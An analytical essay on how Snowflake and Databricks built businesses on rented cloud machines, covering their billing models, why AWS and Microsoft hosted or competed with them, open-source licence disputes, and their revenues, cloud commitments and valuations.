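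In June 2025, Microsoft and Databricks extended the arrangement early for several more years (Databricks, 2025). DataOps Leadership's *Long Read; Databricks vs. Snowflake; the Final Chapter*, an opinionated newsletter piece, claims that Azure Databricks "prints money for Azure". It gives no figures, but Microsoft is unlikely to have renewed a deal that was losing it money.

Databricks added Google Cloud in 2021. The company said at its 2022 conference that over 80% of its enterprise customers used more than one cloud, according to Harrison and Odum. A platform that works the same way on all three clouds is useful to such customers, and none of the cloud providers has much reason to build one.

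### Who pays for the machines

Databricks charges for its software in Databricks Units, or DBUs, which measure processing capacity. On Microsoft's price list, a machine with 4 virtual processors counts as 0.75 DBU an hour and a similar one with 64 counts as 12, so the software fee rises in proportion to the machine's size. In the "classic" arrangement, the machines run in the customer's own cloud account. The customer pays the cloud provider for machines, storage and networking, and separately pays Databricks for DBUs (on Azure, both charges go through Microsoft). Any discount the customer has negotiated on its machines also applies to the ones running Databricks.

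Snowflake rents the machines itself and charges customers in credits. According to Espresso AI's *Snowflake and Databricks Pricing*, a credit costs about $2 to $4, depending on the edition, and the price includes the machines. Databricks now also sells a "serverless" version that works the same way, using machines in its own cloud account. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, put typical AWS prices in March 2026 at about 22 cents per DBU for classic SQL work and 75 cents for serverless. Much of the difference is machine rental that used to appear on a separate bill.

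Suppose three customers each spend $100 in total on the same analysis, which needs $30 worth of rented machines and storage. The supplier has another $5 of direct costs, such as customer support.

| Invented figures | Snowflake | Databricks, classic | Databricks, serverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays data platform | $100 | $70 | $100 |
| Customer pays cloud provider | $0 | $30 | $0 |
| Data platform pays cloud provider | $30 | $0 | $30 |
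| Platform's other direct costs | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Platform's gross profit | $65 | $65 | $65 |
| Platform's gross margin | 65% | 93% | 65% |

The customer spends the same amount in each case, the cloud provider receives $30, and the platform makes a gross profit of $65. Yet Snowflake reports 43% more revenue than Databricks does under the classic arrangement, and Databricks appears to have a far better margin. The only difference is whether the platform or the customer pays the cloud provider, so the higher margin is not evidence that Databricks has more power over its customers or suppliers.

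The difference in billing also distorts revenue growth. If a classic customer switches to serverless and keeps spending $100 in total, Databricks' revenue rises from $70 to $100 and its margin drops by 28 percentage points, but its gross profit doesn't change. The investor Tomasz Tunguz compared the two companies' quarterly revenues and found that Databricks had moved from $220 million behind Snowflake to $120 million ahead in two years. In that comparison, classic billing makes Databricks look smaller than it would under Snowflake's method, and any shift to serverless makes its growth look faster. Gross profit in dollars is a fairer measure because it excludes machine rental, whether the customer or Databricks pays for it.

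### Two routes into one market

Snowflake's founders spent about three years building a finished product for analysts who knew SQL, and nobody could use it without paying Snowflake. Databricks' founders had thousands of lines of working code and a community of programmers before they had a company, but their customers could always run Spark themselves or buy it from Amazon. While Snowflake had to keep ahead of Redshift, Databricks had to outdo other companies' versions of its own software, which helps to explain why it kept adding proprietary parts.

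Each company then moved towards the other's customers. Databricks introduced a service for SQL reports in November 2020, and Snowflake added tools for Python programmers and support for Iceberg, an open table format. In 2022, Harrison and Odum thought that most customers would use both, Snowflake for reports and Databricks for data science, but that the gap between the two products was closing quickly.

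Snowflake and Databricks also have different relationships with the cloud providers. Snowflake comes between the provider and the customer, who may not know which machines it is using. Classic Databricks leaves the customer with a direct cloud bill that grows as they use more Databricks, and on Azure, Microsoft also handles the sale. This makes Databricks an easier partner for the cloud providers but gives Microsoft more control. Microsoft now sells its own data platform, Fabric, and DataOps Leadership expects Databricks to face a longer and more painful fight with Microsoft than Snowflake will.

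## Why did cloud providers leave room for rivals, and when did they not?

In late 2016 Snowflake ran only on AWS and competed with Redshift, AWS's own data warehouse. Snowflake's chief executive, Bob Muglia, told GeekWire that AWS sells computing and storage time whether a customer runs Redshift or Snowflake, "so our success is their success, to some extent". The qualification is needed because AWS keeps the profit on the software only when the customer runs Redshift.

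### When hosting a rival pays

Suppose a cloud provider earns a profit of h when it hosts one of the rival's sales, and p when it sells its own product, including the profit on the machines underneath. If the provider turned the rival away, a share d of the rival's customers would buy the provider's product instead. The rest would go to another cloud, keep their old system or do without. For every 100 customers, hosting earns 100 × h and turning the rival away earns 100 × d × p. Hosting therefore pays if

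h > d × p

As an example with invented figures, a provider might earn $10 (h) from hosting each of a rival's customers and $50 (p) from each customer who buys its own product. Hosting 100 of the rival's customers would earn it $1,000. If it turned them away, more than 20 would have to switch to its product for it to earn more. Hosting therefore earns more whenever the share who would switch (d) is below 0.2, even though each sale of the provider's own product earns five times as much.

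Competition between clouds reduces the share of a rival's customers that a provider would win by shutting the rival out. If only one provider rents out suitable machines, a customer who wants a cloud data warehouse and can't have the rival's will probably take the provider's. If two other clouds also host the rival, most of its customers can switch clouds and keep using it.

| Invented figures, per 100 of the rival's customers | Only one cloud | Two other clouds host the rival |
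|---|---|---|
| Would switch to the provider's product | 60 | 15 |
| Provider's profit from hosting | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Provider's profit from turning the rival away | $3,000 | $750 |

Competition can also make hosting a rival less attractive, because a rival that can move its business to another cloud can bargain for cheaper machines. If h fell from $10 to $7, the provider would earn only $700 by hosting. With d at 0.15, it would do slightly better by turning the rival away. But customers who leave may take other work with them. If 40 of the 100 customers also moved their websites and storage to another cloud, and the provider had earned $20 of profit from that business on each, turning the rival away would cost it a further $800, making hosting the better choice by a wide margin.

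A better rival can raise total demand for the cloud. Suppose a rival has 100 customers, 30 of whom would otherwise have bought the provider's warehouse. Hosting the rival earns the provider $1,000, and turning it away earns $1,500. The rival then improves its product and wins another 100 customers, all of whom would otherwise have kept using their own servers. This lowers d from 0.3 to 0.15, and hosting now earns $2,000, while turning the rival away still earns $1,500. But the result depends on where the new customers come from. If 50 of them would otherwise have bought the provider's product, d would rise to 0.4, and the rival's improvement would leave the provider worse off.

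The real values of h, p and d are secret, and AWS may not know d very well. AWS also had more than two options. For several years it hosted Snowflake, charged it for the hosting, and still tried to sell Redshift.

### From tolerating Snowflake to selling it

Colleen Kapase, Snowflake's head of partnerships, recalled in CRN's *AWS And Snowflake* that in 2015 the AWS and Snowflake sales teams simply competed. When Snowflake won a customer, AWS "tolerated" it. The companies had only about 30 joint deals before 2019. In 2016 Muglia described a friendlier relationship, in which AWS had helped sponsor Snowflake's ten-city tour and its sales staff joined Snowflake's sales calls. Both accounts could be accurate, because Amazon as a whole gains from renting machines to Snowflake, but an employee whose bonus depends on Redshift doesn't. A manager at Slalom, a consulting firm that works with both companies,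 told CRN that until around 2020 AWS teams with such incentives occasionally pressed the firm to favour Redshift.

In December 2020 AWS began paying its sales staff for selling partners' software that works with its cloud. Joint sales then spread "like wildfire", according to Kapase. Frank Farrall, who ran Deloitte's alliance with Snowflake, said his team was at first "really quite stunned" when senior AWS account managers started calling to propose Snowflake for particular clients. He thought AWS had realised how much it gained when Snowflake won a client, because it rented out the machines for Snowflake and for the customer's other work with the data.

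Sabina Joseph, who managed AWS's technology partnerships, said the joint effort concentrated on large companies that still ran data warehouses on their own hardware. For these customers, d is likely to be low, because many had turned down Redshift for years. Executives have good reason to praise a partnership when they describe it to a trade magazine, but AWS probably wouldn't have paid its own staff to sell Snowflake if it thought each sale displaced a more profitable one.

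### What customers wanted from an independent company

Companies that used several clouds valued Snowflake and Databricks partly because neither was tied to one provider. A cloud provider couldn't offer the same without making it easier for its own customers to leave.

Specialists also focused on one kind of product, while a cloud provider's engineers and managers had hundreds to look after. Muglia, who had spent 23 years at Microsoft, told GeekWire that Azure's data warehouse was "very deficient" and that he could say so because his own team had built the technology behind it. He rated Redshift much higher. Many companies would also rather pay for a product that is easy to use than assemble one themselves. The Slalom manager described AWS as a "Legoland" of parts from which a customer could build anything, and Snowflake as closer to an "easy button".

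In the past, a large company might need months to approve a specialist as a new supplier. AWS Marketplace, an online catalogue of other companies' software, puts the purchase on the customer's existing AWS bill. The purchase can also count towards the customer's committed spend, the minimum amount it has contracted to buy from AWS over several years.

Suppose a bank has promised to spend $10 million on AWS over three years and is about to finish the period at $9.4 million. It owes AWS the other $600,000 whether or not it uses any more services. If it buys $600,000 of Snowflake through the AWS Marketplace and the purchase counts toward the commitment, the bank gets Snowflake for money it would have had to pay anyway. AWS limits how much of a commitment customers can fill this way, usually to a quarter. AWS gives up $600,000 that it would have received without providing any service, but it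 collects a small fee on the sale and rents machines to Snowflake, and the bank can sign a larger commitment next time with less fear of wasting it.

Snowflake (2026) reported sales through AWS Marketplace of more than $2 billion in 2025 and more than $7 billion since it was first listed there. These totals show that AWS had become an important sales channel for a competitor. Some of the customers who bought through the Marketplace would otherwise have bought directly from Snowflake, so the totals don't measure how much business the Marketplace created.

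Snowflake has also committed to spending growing amounts on AWS. In 2020 it disclosed a promise to spend $1.2 billion through July 2025. In May 2026 it promised to spend $6 billion over five years on AI services and on machines with Graviton processors, which Amazon designs. That is about five times as much per year. A contract of that size makes h large and fairly certain, whereas AWS would have to win Snowflake's customers one at a time to earn p.

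### One monopoly profit, and where the argument fails

Some economists go further and argue that even a monopolist has nothing to gain by taking over its complements, the products that make its own more valuable to buyers. *Antitrust Policy and Vertical Restraints* (2006) calls this the "single monopoly profit" theorem. It is popular with the Chicago School, whose members doubted that companies could often use power in one market to gain it in another.

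Suppose one company owns the only cloud, and its machines cost it $20 per customer. Many firms sell data software, and competition keeps their price down to their cost of $30 per customer. A customer will pay up to $100 for machines and software together, so the cloud company can charge $70 for the machines and make a profit of $50. If it drove out the software firms and sold the whole package for $100, it would spend $20 on machines and $30 on software and still make $50.

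Now suppose the software firms improve their products so that a customer would pay $120, while competition keeps the software price at $30. The cloud company can raise its charge to $90 and make a $70 profit. By this argument, a monopolist should welcome good software from anyone, because it can capture the benefit by charging more for its machines.

Real cloud providers can't do this easily. AWS has competitors, which limit what it can charge for a machine. It also rents the same machines to data companies, online shops and university laboratories at much the same list prices, and a price high enough to capture the value of Snowflake's software would drive the other customers away. To earn the profit on software, AWS has to sell software itself. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) makes a similar point about Amazon's online shop. Amazon sets its fees for outside sellers by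 category, so it can earn more by selling a particularly profitable item itself than by raising the fee on the whole category.

The argument also assumes that competition keeps the software cheap. If a single software firm dominated and charged $60 instead of $30, the cloud monopolist in the first example could charge only $40 for its machines, and its profit would fall from $50 to $20. It could then gain by offering an adequate $30 alternative, even if few customers bought it, because the alternative would force the software firm to cut its price. Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 that two monopolists selling complementary goods together charge more and earn less than a single company selling both would. Redshift may have helped Amazon in this way by limiting what Snowflake could charge.

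In a 1990 article, Whinston found a more aggressive motive for tying, which means selling one product only to buyers who also take another. Garcés, in *An Introduction to Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston*, credits the article with the first formal proof that tying could shut competitors out of a second market. That market must have fixed costs of entry and imperfect competition. It also matters that some customers use the second product without the monopolist's first one.

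For example, a database company might spend $60 million a year on development and earn a gross profit of $50 million from customers on the largest cloud and $50 million from customers elsewhere, which leaves it with $40 million. If the largest cloud's provider bundles its own database with its machines and takes all the company's customers on that cloud, the company has $50 million left to cover $60 million of costs, and it closes. The provider can then sell its database to the customers elsewhere with one fewer competitor. This motive for bundling is probably weak for AWS, which doesn't offer Redshift on Azure or Google Cloud and so couldn't sell it to most of the customers that Snowflake would leave behind.

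A complement can also threaten the product it complements. Microsoft fought the Netscape web browser in the 1990s partly because it feared that programs written for the browser would run on any operating system, which would make Windows easier to replace. Snowflake runs on all three large clouds, which makes them more interchangeable. That gave AWS a reason to be wary of Snowflake even while Snowflake was paying to use its cloud.

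### When the provider could sell the same program

AWS competed much harder against companies that gave away their code. A provider that runs open-source software as a paid service can offer customers the exact program they want, so d is high. Somebody else has paid for most of the development, so p is high too. The companies behind three popular programs changed their licences to try to stop this.

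**MongoDB and DocumentDB.** MongoDB makes a database that stores records as flexible documents instead of rows in a table. Until October 2018 its code was available under the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the modifications. MongoDB then switched to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). A company that sells SSPL software as a service must publish the code of everything it uses to run the service, including its management and backup tools, a condition that large cloud providers were unlikely to accept.

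In January 2019 AWS launched DocumentDB, a database that accepts commands written for a 2017 version of MongoDB. AWS didn't need MongoDB's code for this, but it had to imitate the product's behaviour piece by piece, and it didn't support every feature. MongoDB put its effort into Atlas, its own hosted service, which runs on all three clouds, and in 2022 it signed an agreement with AWS to sell Atlas together. MongoDB's revenue was about $267 million in the year to January 2019. MongoDB (2026) reported $2.46 billion for the year to January 2026, roughly nine times as much, and more than 65,200 customers. Growth then sped up, and in September 2026 MongoDB announced that quarterly revenue had risen 30% in a year to $771.8 million.

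**Elastic and OpenSearch.** Elastic makes Elasticsearch, which companies use to search websites, documents and system logs. It released the main program under the Apache licence, which lets anyone sell a service based on the code. AWS had sold one since 2015 under the name Amazon Elasticsearch Service, and Elastic sued over the name in 2019. In January 2021 Elastic changed the licensing of new versions, offering a choice between the SSPL and its own licence, which forbids selling the software as a hosted service. Its chief executive, Shay Banon, explained the change in a blog post titled "Amazon: NOT OK".

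AWS announced within days that it would develop its own version, or fork, from the last Apache-licensed release. It named the fork OpenSearch. The companies settled the lawsuit in 2022, and AWS changed the name of its service. In 2024 Elastic again offered an open-source license, the AGPL, as an option, and AWS transferred OpenSearch to a foundation. Elastic's revenue rose from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to $1.48 billion in the year to April 2025, but its annual growth slowed from 42% to 17%. Growth slowed at many software companies in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of Elastic's slowdown Amazon caused.

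**Redis and Valkey.** Redis keeps data in memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. Its licence was even more permissive than Elastic's, and AWS had sold a hosted version since 2013. In March 2024 the company, also called Redis, switched to licences that stop cloud providers from selling new versions without a deal. Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced a fork called Valkey with support from AWS, Google and Oracle. AWS priced its Valkey service 20% to 33% below its Redis service. Microsoft made a deal with Redis instead and kept selling the original. Redis added the AGPL as a licence option in May 2025. The company is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so its finances since the fork are hard to judge.

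The old licences probably explain much of the difference. MongoDB had never used a permissive licence, so AWS could only build an imitation. Elastic and Redis had released complete products under licences that let AWS take over development in a fork, and a new licence doesn't apply to versions already released. By the time Redis changed its licence, AWS had been selling Redis's software for more than ten years and had many customers to move to the fork.

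MongoDB grew ninefold even though Amazon, a large supplier, sold a cheaper near-copy, DocumentDB. It might have grown faster without that competition. Snowflake never published its warehouse's code, so it never faced this particular problem. Databricks did face it with Spark, which is why it added proprietary features.

### Microsoft enters with Fabric

Microsoft became a stronger competitor in data platforms fairly late. It announced Fabric in May 2023 and made it generally available that November. Fabric combines data loading, a warehouse, Spark and the Power BI reporting tool, and customers buy a single pool of computing capacity for all of them. It stores tables in Databricks' open-source Delta Lake format. By April 2025, Fabric had more than 21,000 paying customers, according to Microsoft.

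The hosting condition helps to explain why Microsoft would do this while it was still selling Azure Databricks. Many companies already used Power BI and bought Microsoft's software under one large contract. Fabric was easy for them to adopt, so d was probably higher than it had been for Microsoft's earlier warehouse, which Muglia had criticised. Other customers wanted Databricks and might have followed it to AWS, so Microsoft had good reason to renew its partnership with Databricks in 2025 even while it sold Fabric.

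Fabric also shows why d shouldn't be treated as fixed. A provider's early product may be too weak to attract many of the rival's customers, so hosting the rival is an easy decision. Ten years later, the provider has learned what customers want, partly by watching what they buy from the rival.

### What happens when platform owners enter

Researchers have studied this problem on other platforms whose owners compete with companies that sell through them or build on them. In June 2013, Zhu and Liu collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered on Amazon, in categories such as toys, electronics and sports equipment. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

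Amazon tended to choose products that were selling well. The odds of entry were 25% higher for products with an average rating above four stars than for products with no ratings, and higher for more expensive products and those with more sellers. Amazon tended to avoid products that took more work to sell. The odds of entry were about 10% lower for each additional customer question that sellers answered per month. Zhu and Liu couldn't tell whether Amazon wanted to avoid that work or to keep sellers willing to do it.

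If the rate of 3% in ten months stayed constant, it would add up to about 31% of products over ten years, and a hit product would face a higher risk.

Zhu and Liu matched each product that Amazon had started to sell with a similar one that it hadn't. Prices were about the same, but outside sellers' shipping fees were $1.84 higher on average, and the products that Amazon sold ranked much better in sales. Outside sellers were six percentage points more likely to have dropped a product if Amazon had started selling it. Zhu and Liu also compared 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones. The affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to the others, so the discouragement extended well beyond the products that Amazon had started to sell.

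Intel behaved differently, according to a case study that Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson conducted inside the company and published in 2007. Intel sold processors and needed other companies to make devices and software that gave people a reason to buy faster computers. Those companies had to invest heavily in products that worked only with Intel's technology, and they knew Intel could later cut into their profits. As Zhu and Liu summarise the findings, Intel competed with them only when their products contained new interfaces to its platform, and even then it used its internal organisation to signal that it wanted them to make money. An earlier book by Gawer and Michael Cusumano describes cases in which Intel entered a market because it was unhappy with other companies' products and hoped to push them to improve.

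Zhu and Liu think Amazon and Intel differ because of how much outside companies must invest. A shopkeeper can list a toy on Amazon for a few weeks' profit and leave if Amazon copies the idea. A company deciding whether to spend years on a device for Intel's next processor first needs some assurance that Intel won't copy it. Without that assurance, fewer such devices would be made and Intel would sell fewer processors.

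Companies can also react before the platform's owner starts competing with them. To identify when Android developers faced this threat, Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, used Apple's behaviour to predict Google's. They found 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple began competing with iPhone app developers. Google entered the same area on Android in 84% of them, usually after Apple, so Android developers could treat Apple's entry as a warning.

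The study covered three such warnings, about flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app. Relative to other developers in the same categories, threatened Android developers reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1% and raised those apps' prices by 1.8%. They updated their other apps 4% more and introduced 3% to 10% more new ones. Developers with popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8%, perhaps to prepare to compete with Google or to attract a buyer. An earlier version of the study, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (Wen and Zhu, 2016), found that developers cut innovation on the affected apps further once Google entered.

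The evidence above covers only three kinds of app, and other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examined 6,620 apps around Google's launch of Google Photos in 2015 and found that major updates to competing photography apps became 9.6% more likely. Yu's *Choosing Product Space* found that Apple's entry into a group of similar apps raised sales of outside developers' apps, while Google's entry lowered them.

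*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) may explain some of this disagreement. The title is developers' slang that dates from when Apple built the functions of an outside search app, Watson, into its own product, Sherlock. Leyden studied 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple entered an app market, and compared the apps there with similar ones in Google's store, where Apple's entry should have had little effect. On average, Apple's entry reduced the number of new competing apps by about 22% but had no detectable effect on how many existing apps left. The effects varied greatly between markets, and many markets showed none. Existing apps that were clearly different from Apple's product gained ratings, a rough sign of demand, but the gains faded for the closest substitutes. Prices changed much more when Apple built a feature into the phone's operating system than when it released a separate app.

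Some of this probably applies to cloud software. AWS also targeted products that were already popular, including Elasticsearch, Redis and Spark. Databases are more like Intel's complements than like toys, because they take years to build and customers expect expert help with them. This should make a provider slower to enter and more anxious to keep its partners investing. Fabric is more like an operating system feature, since it comes in a package many customers already use. Leyden's results on distance would also favour a company like early Snowflake, whose product worked very differently from Redshift, over one whose software Amazon could run unchanged.

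Software companies that sell on several platforms can also shift their effort away from one that competes with them. After Apple released its Files app in 2017, developers who sold only through Apple's store worked harder on their competing apps, while those who also sold through Google's store shifted their effort there, according to Leyden's summary of Kapacinskaite (2024), in *Competing with the platform*. AWS knows that Snowflake and MongoDB can likewise put more work into Azure if AWS becomes difficult to work with.

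The sizes of these effects shouldn't be applied to cloud databases. Amazon decides which offer a shopper sees first in its shop, and the shopper can change sellers with a click, whereas a company choosing a data warehouse runs trials, negotiates a contract and may take a year or more to move its data. None of these studies measured what happens to a database company when its cloud provider launches a competing database.

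### The companies missing from the count

Snowflake and Databricks are the usual examples because they succeeded, which makes them poor evidence of how often such companies succeed. Two big winners would mean a success rate of 10% if 20 start-ups had tried to build large data platforms on rented machines, but only 1% if 200 had tried. The difference would have mattered a great deal to an investor in 2012, but we can't work out the rate by studying only the two winners.

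Cloudera, Hortonworks and MapR were the best-known companies selling Hadoop when Snowflake and Databricks began, and they raised large sums from investors. Cloudera and Hortonworks merged in 2019, and private equity firms bought the combined company two years later for $5.3 billion, a small fraction of what Snowflake was then worth. MapR ran short of money and sold its business to Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2019. Cheap hosted Hadoop from cloud providers contributed to their trouble, but so did competition from Snowflake and Databricks and the complexity of Hadoop itself.

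The licence conflicts are a similarly biased sample. MongoDB, Elastic and Redis were all large enough to hire lawyers and make headlines. A ten-person company that gave up after AWS added its main feature to an existing service would have left little public record.

Counting failures can overstate the harm from a platform's entry, because many of the businesses would have failed anyway. In Zhu and Liu's data, more than 40% of outside sellers stopped offering a given product within ten months even when Amazon didn't enter. When Amazon did enter, nearly half stopped, a difference of six percentage points. Counting failures can also understate the harm, because it misses companies that were never founded. Leyden found that Apple's entry deterred newcomers without driving out existing apps.

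Nobody seems to have compiled the data needed to calculate a proper survival rate. That would require a list of every company that set out in, say, 2012 to sell data software on rented machines, and a record of which ones their cloud provider later competed against.

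## Who earned the revenue and the profit in the cloud?

Listed companies have to publish their accounts, so we can work out how much revenue each layer took in, at least among those companies. *The Race to Capture Value* (Lauten and George, 2023) adds up the revenue of 262 listed companies that sell software to businesses, from 2003 to early 2023. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that published the study, wanted to use the history of the cloud to predict who would make money from AI.

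### Twenty years of software revenue

The companies' combined revenue grew from $99 billion to $587 billion. Infrastructure revenue grew about fivefold, from roughly $69 billion to $356 billion, while application revenue grew almost eightfold, from $30 billion to $231 billion. Infrastructure's share of the total fell from about 70% to 60%, although it added more revenue than applications did.

Lauten and George used "infrastructure" broadly. None of the three big clouds existed in 2003, so the $69 billion must have come mostly from older products such as operating systems and databases. By 2023 AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together had run-rate revenue of $173 billion, or 30% of the total for all 262 companies. Excluding them, infrastructure made up only about 44% of the remaining revenue. Infrastructure kept most of its share because three very large companies built cloud businesses.

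The study also found that newer companies had taken $112 billion of the $231 billion in applications, or almost half, but only 40% of the $356 billion in infrastructure. Lauten and George thought this fitted the common view that applications are easier to replace. A company can switch its sales software fairly quickly, but it hesitates to replace the systems that everything else runs on, which gives the older suppliers time to adapt.

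That comparison depends heavily on how the study defined a start-up. Lauten and George counted a company as an incumbent if it listed its shares before the Nasdaq hit its low in 2002, and as a start-up if it listed later. This makes Amazon and Microsoft incumbents and Google, which listed in 2004, a start-up. AWS's revenue therefore counts as a success for the incumbents, although Amazon was an online retailer with no cloud business to defend when it launched EC2 in 2006.

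Lauten and George put AWS's share of the cloud market at 33%, Azure's at 22% and Google Cloud's at 10%. If the $173 billion divides in the same proportions, AWS had about $88 billion of it. Counting AWS as a newcomer would raise the newcomers' share of infrastructure from 40% to about 65%, well above their share of applications, which would reverse the result. Counting it as an incumbent makes sense for a founder who wants to know whether a company without a wealthy parent company can break into the market, but is little help in judging whether new infrastructure products beat old ones.

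The study also left out private companies, so it counted none of Databricks' revenue, even though Lauten and George named Databricks as a company with technology that was hard to copy. This understates the newcomers' share. Andreessen Horowitz invests in Databricks (Databricks, 2026) and earns money when start-ups do well. The totals come from published accounts, so this interest probably affected the framing more than the numbers.

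Totals like these also count some money twice, such as the fees Snowflake pays AWS. Snowflake has disclosed how much it promised to pay its suppliers, which gives a rough idea of how much is counted twice in its case.

### What Snowflake promised to pay

Snowflake disclosed in the prospectus for its 2020 listing that it had agreed to spend $1.2 billion on cloud infrastructure between August 2020 and July 2025. RedMonk's *By The Numbers #19* lists the yearly amounts as $115 million, $185 million, $250 million, $300 million and $350 million. Snowflake didn't name the provider, but it ran a "substantial majority" of its business on AWS. Asana, whose project management software needs far less rented computing than a data platform, filed its own prospectus at about the same time and had committed only $20 million over two years.

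In 2023, Snowflake replaced the AWS contract with a larger one worth $2.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Snowflake commits $6bn to AWS over five years*. The $6 billion contract followed in May 2026. In December 2026, Snowflake made a new commitment to Azure. In *Snowflake names new CFO while boosting forecast on 45% product revenue growth*, Estrada (2026) described it as "multibillion" and lasting about five years. The earlier Azure commitment was $1 billion over five years, as Reuters' *Snowflake lifts annual product revenue forecast, deepens Microsoft Azure partnership* (2026) also reported.

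| Snowflake's commitment | Provider | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to July 2025 | Unnamed, almost certainly AWS | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| 2023 renewal | AWS | $2.5 billion | Length not reported |
| June 2023 to May 2028 | Unnamed, probably Azure | $1 billion | $200 million |
| November 2025 to October 2030 | Unnamed | $530 million | $106 million |
| Five years, signed May 2026 | AWS | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
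| About five years, announced December 2026 | Azure | Several billion dollars | Exact sum not reported |

These sums are minimums, and Snowflake pays more if it uses more. Snowflake's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its annual accounts, describes how the minimums work in the third and fourth contracts in the table. If Snowflake spends less than the minimum, it has to pay the difference at the end, but it can then use some or all of that payment for cloud services over the following year.

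Snowflake doesn't always spend far more than its contracts' minimums. By the end of January 2026, 32 months into the 60-month contract that was probably with Azure, it had spent about $470 million of the $1 billion minimum, compared with $533 million at an even pace. Snowflake signed a much larger Azure contract less than a year later, so it must have expected its use to speed up.

Snowflake reported product revenue, which is what customers pay to use its platform, of $1.23 billion in the quarter to January 2026. This rose to $1.33 billion, $1.49 billion and $1.68 billion in the next three quarters, for a total of $5.73 billion. The new AWS contract averages $1.2 billion a year, or 21% of that total, but the first year's minimum may be well below the average. If the minimums rise in the same proportions as in the 2020 contract, they would be $575 million in the first year, about 10% of the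 same total, and $1.75 billion in the fifth.

Snowflake probably spends more than this on the cloud, because these figures are minimums and exclude Azure and at least one other contract. Even so, the cloud providers seem to get a fairly modest part of what Snowflake's customers pay. Snowflake spends most of the rest on its own staff.

Snowflake depends on AWS far more than AWS depends on Snowflake. AWS's sales are running at $184 billion a year, so Snowflake's $1.2 billion would be about 0.65% of them, while most of Snowflake's customers are on AWS. In its 2020 prospectus, parts of which RedMonk reproduced, Snowflake warned investors that a cloud provider could use its position to bundle competing products, charge Snowflake unfavourable prices or shut it out of sales. Running on several clouds gives Snowflake some protection, and in the quarter to October 2026 it also agreed to bring its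 warehouse to Oracle's cloud (Wheatley, 2026, *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*).

### AWS's profit and Snowflake's loss

AWS had sales of $45.98 billion and operating income of $17.77 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That is an operating margin of 38.6%. Its operating income for the quarter was about ten times Snowflake's revenue.

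In the quarter to October, Snowflake had revenue of $1.74 billion and a net loss of $228.8 million, down from $294 million a year earlier. For every $100 of sales, AWS made an operating profit of about $39 and Snowflake made a net loss of about $13. Unlike operating profit, net loss also includes interest, investment gains and tax, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

Snowflake is profitable on the measure it prefers, an "adjusted" operating margin that leaves out certain costs, mainly the shares it gives to employees. It expects this margin to be 15% for the full year. The excluded costs are large. Brad Floering, who became chief financial officer on 1 December, will get a salary of $500,000, a target bonus of the same amount and $20 million in stock awards, according to Estrada. Paying people in shares doesn't use up cash, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller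 part of the company, so the ordinary net loss better measures what the owners have earned.

If AWS made its average margin on $1.2 billion a year from Snowflake, its operating profit from hosting the company would be roughly $460 million a year. A customer this large surely gets a discount, so the real margin is probably lower, but even at half the average margin AWS would make more than $230 million. AWS is therefore very likely making money on the arrangement, while Snowflake, which earns much more revenue from it, is losing about $900 million a year.

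AWS's profit requires a lot of capital, however. Amazon (2026) reported that over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in, mainly because it was buying equipment and buildings for AI. A year earlier it had a surplus of $14.8 billion. Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use, so most of this spending hasn't yet reduced AWS's reported profit. Databricks, which buys hardly any machines, reported positive adjusted free cash flow over the 12 months before August 2026. Databricks therefore had a better year than Amazon in cash terms, though much of Amazon's spending should bring in revenue later.

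### What investors think the companies are worth

Databricks raised $5 billion in August 2026 at a valuation of $190 billion. Snowflake's market value was $105.7 billion on 2 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake Is Growing Product Revenue at 45%, Four Quarters Running* (2026), and InTickers' *Snowflake Inc. (SNOW) Stock Analysis* put it at $103.3 billion three days later.

| | AWS | Snowflake | Databricks |
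|---|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | $184 billion | $7.0 billion | Over $7 billion |
| Growth over a year | 39% | 43% | Over 80% |
| Latest quarterly profit | $17.8 billion (operating) | −$0.2 billion (net) | Not public |
| Market value | No separate share price | About $105 billion | $190 billion |
| Market value per dollar of revenue | – | $15 | $27 |

Snowflake and Databricks have almost the same revenue, but investors valued Databricks at about 80% more, presumably because it is growing almost twice as fast. Databricks may also earn more gross profit per dollar of revenue because of its classic billing. The valuations aren't fully comparable, because Snowflake's shares trade publicly every day, while a small group of investors agreed Databricks' price in a private deal. Investors in private rounds often get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, which can make the headline valuation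 too high.

AWS would be worth about $1.4 trillion if investors paid 20 times its current annual rate of operating profit. The multiple is a guess, but at that price AWS would be worth almost five times as much as Snowflake and Databricks combined. Its value per dollar of revenue would be less than $8, about half of Snowflake's.

AWS is far ahead on revenue, profit and probably total market value, while Snowflake and Databricks are ahead on growth and market value per dollar of revenue. Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A founder deciding whether to build on someone else's cloud doesn't need to earn more than Amazon, and the two data platforms have gone from nothing to a combined value of almost $300 billion since 2012. But Snowflake would need to make more than $5 billion a year to justify its current price at 20 times earnings, and it hasn't yet shown that it can make an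 ordinary profit.

### Would software companies be worth more without the cloud?

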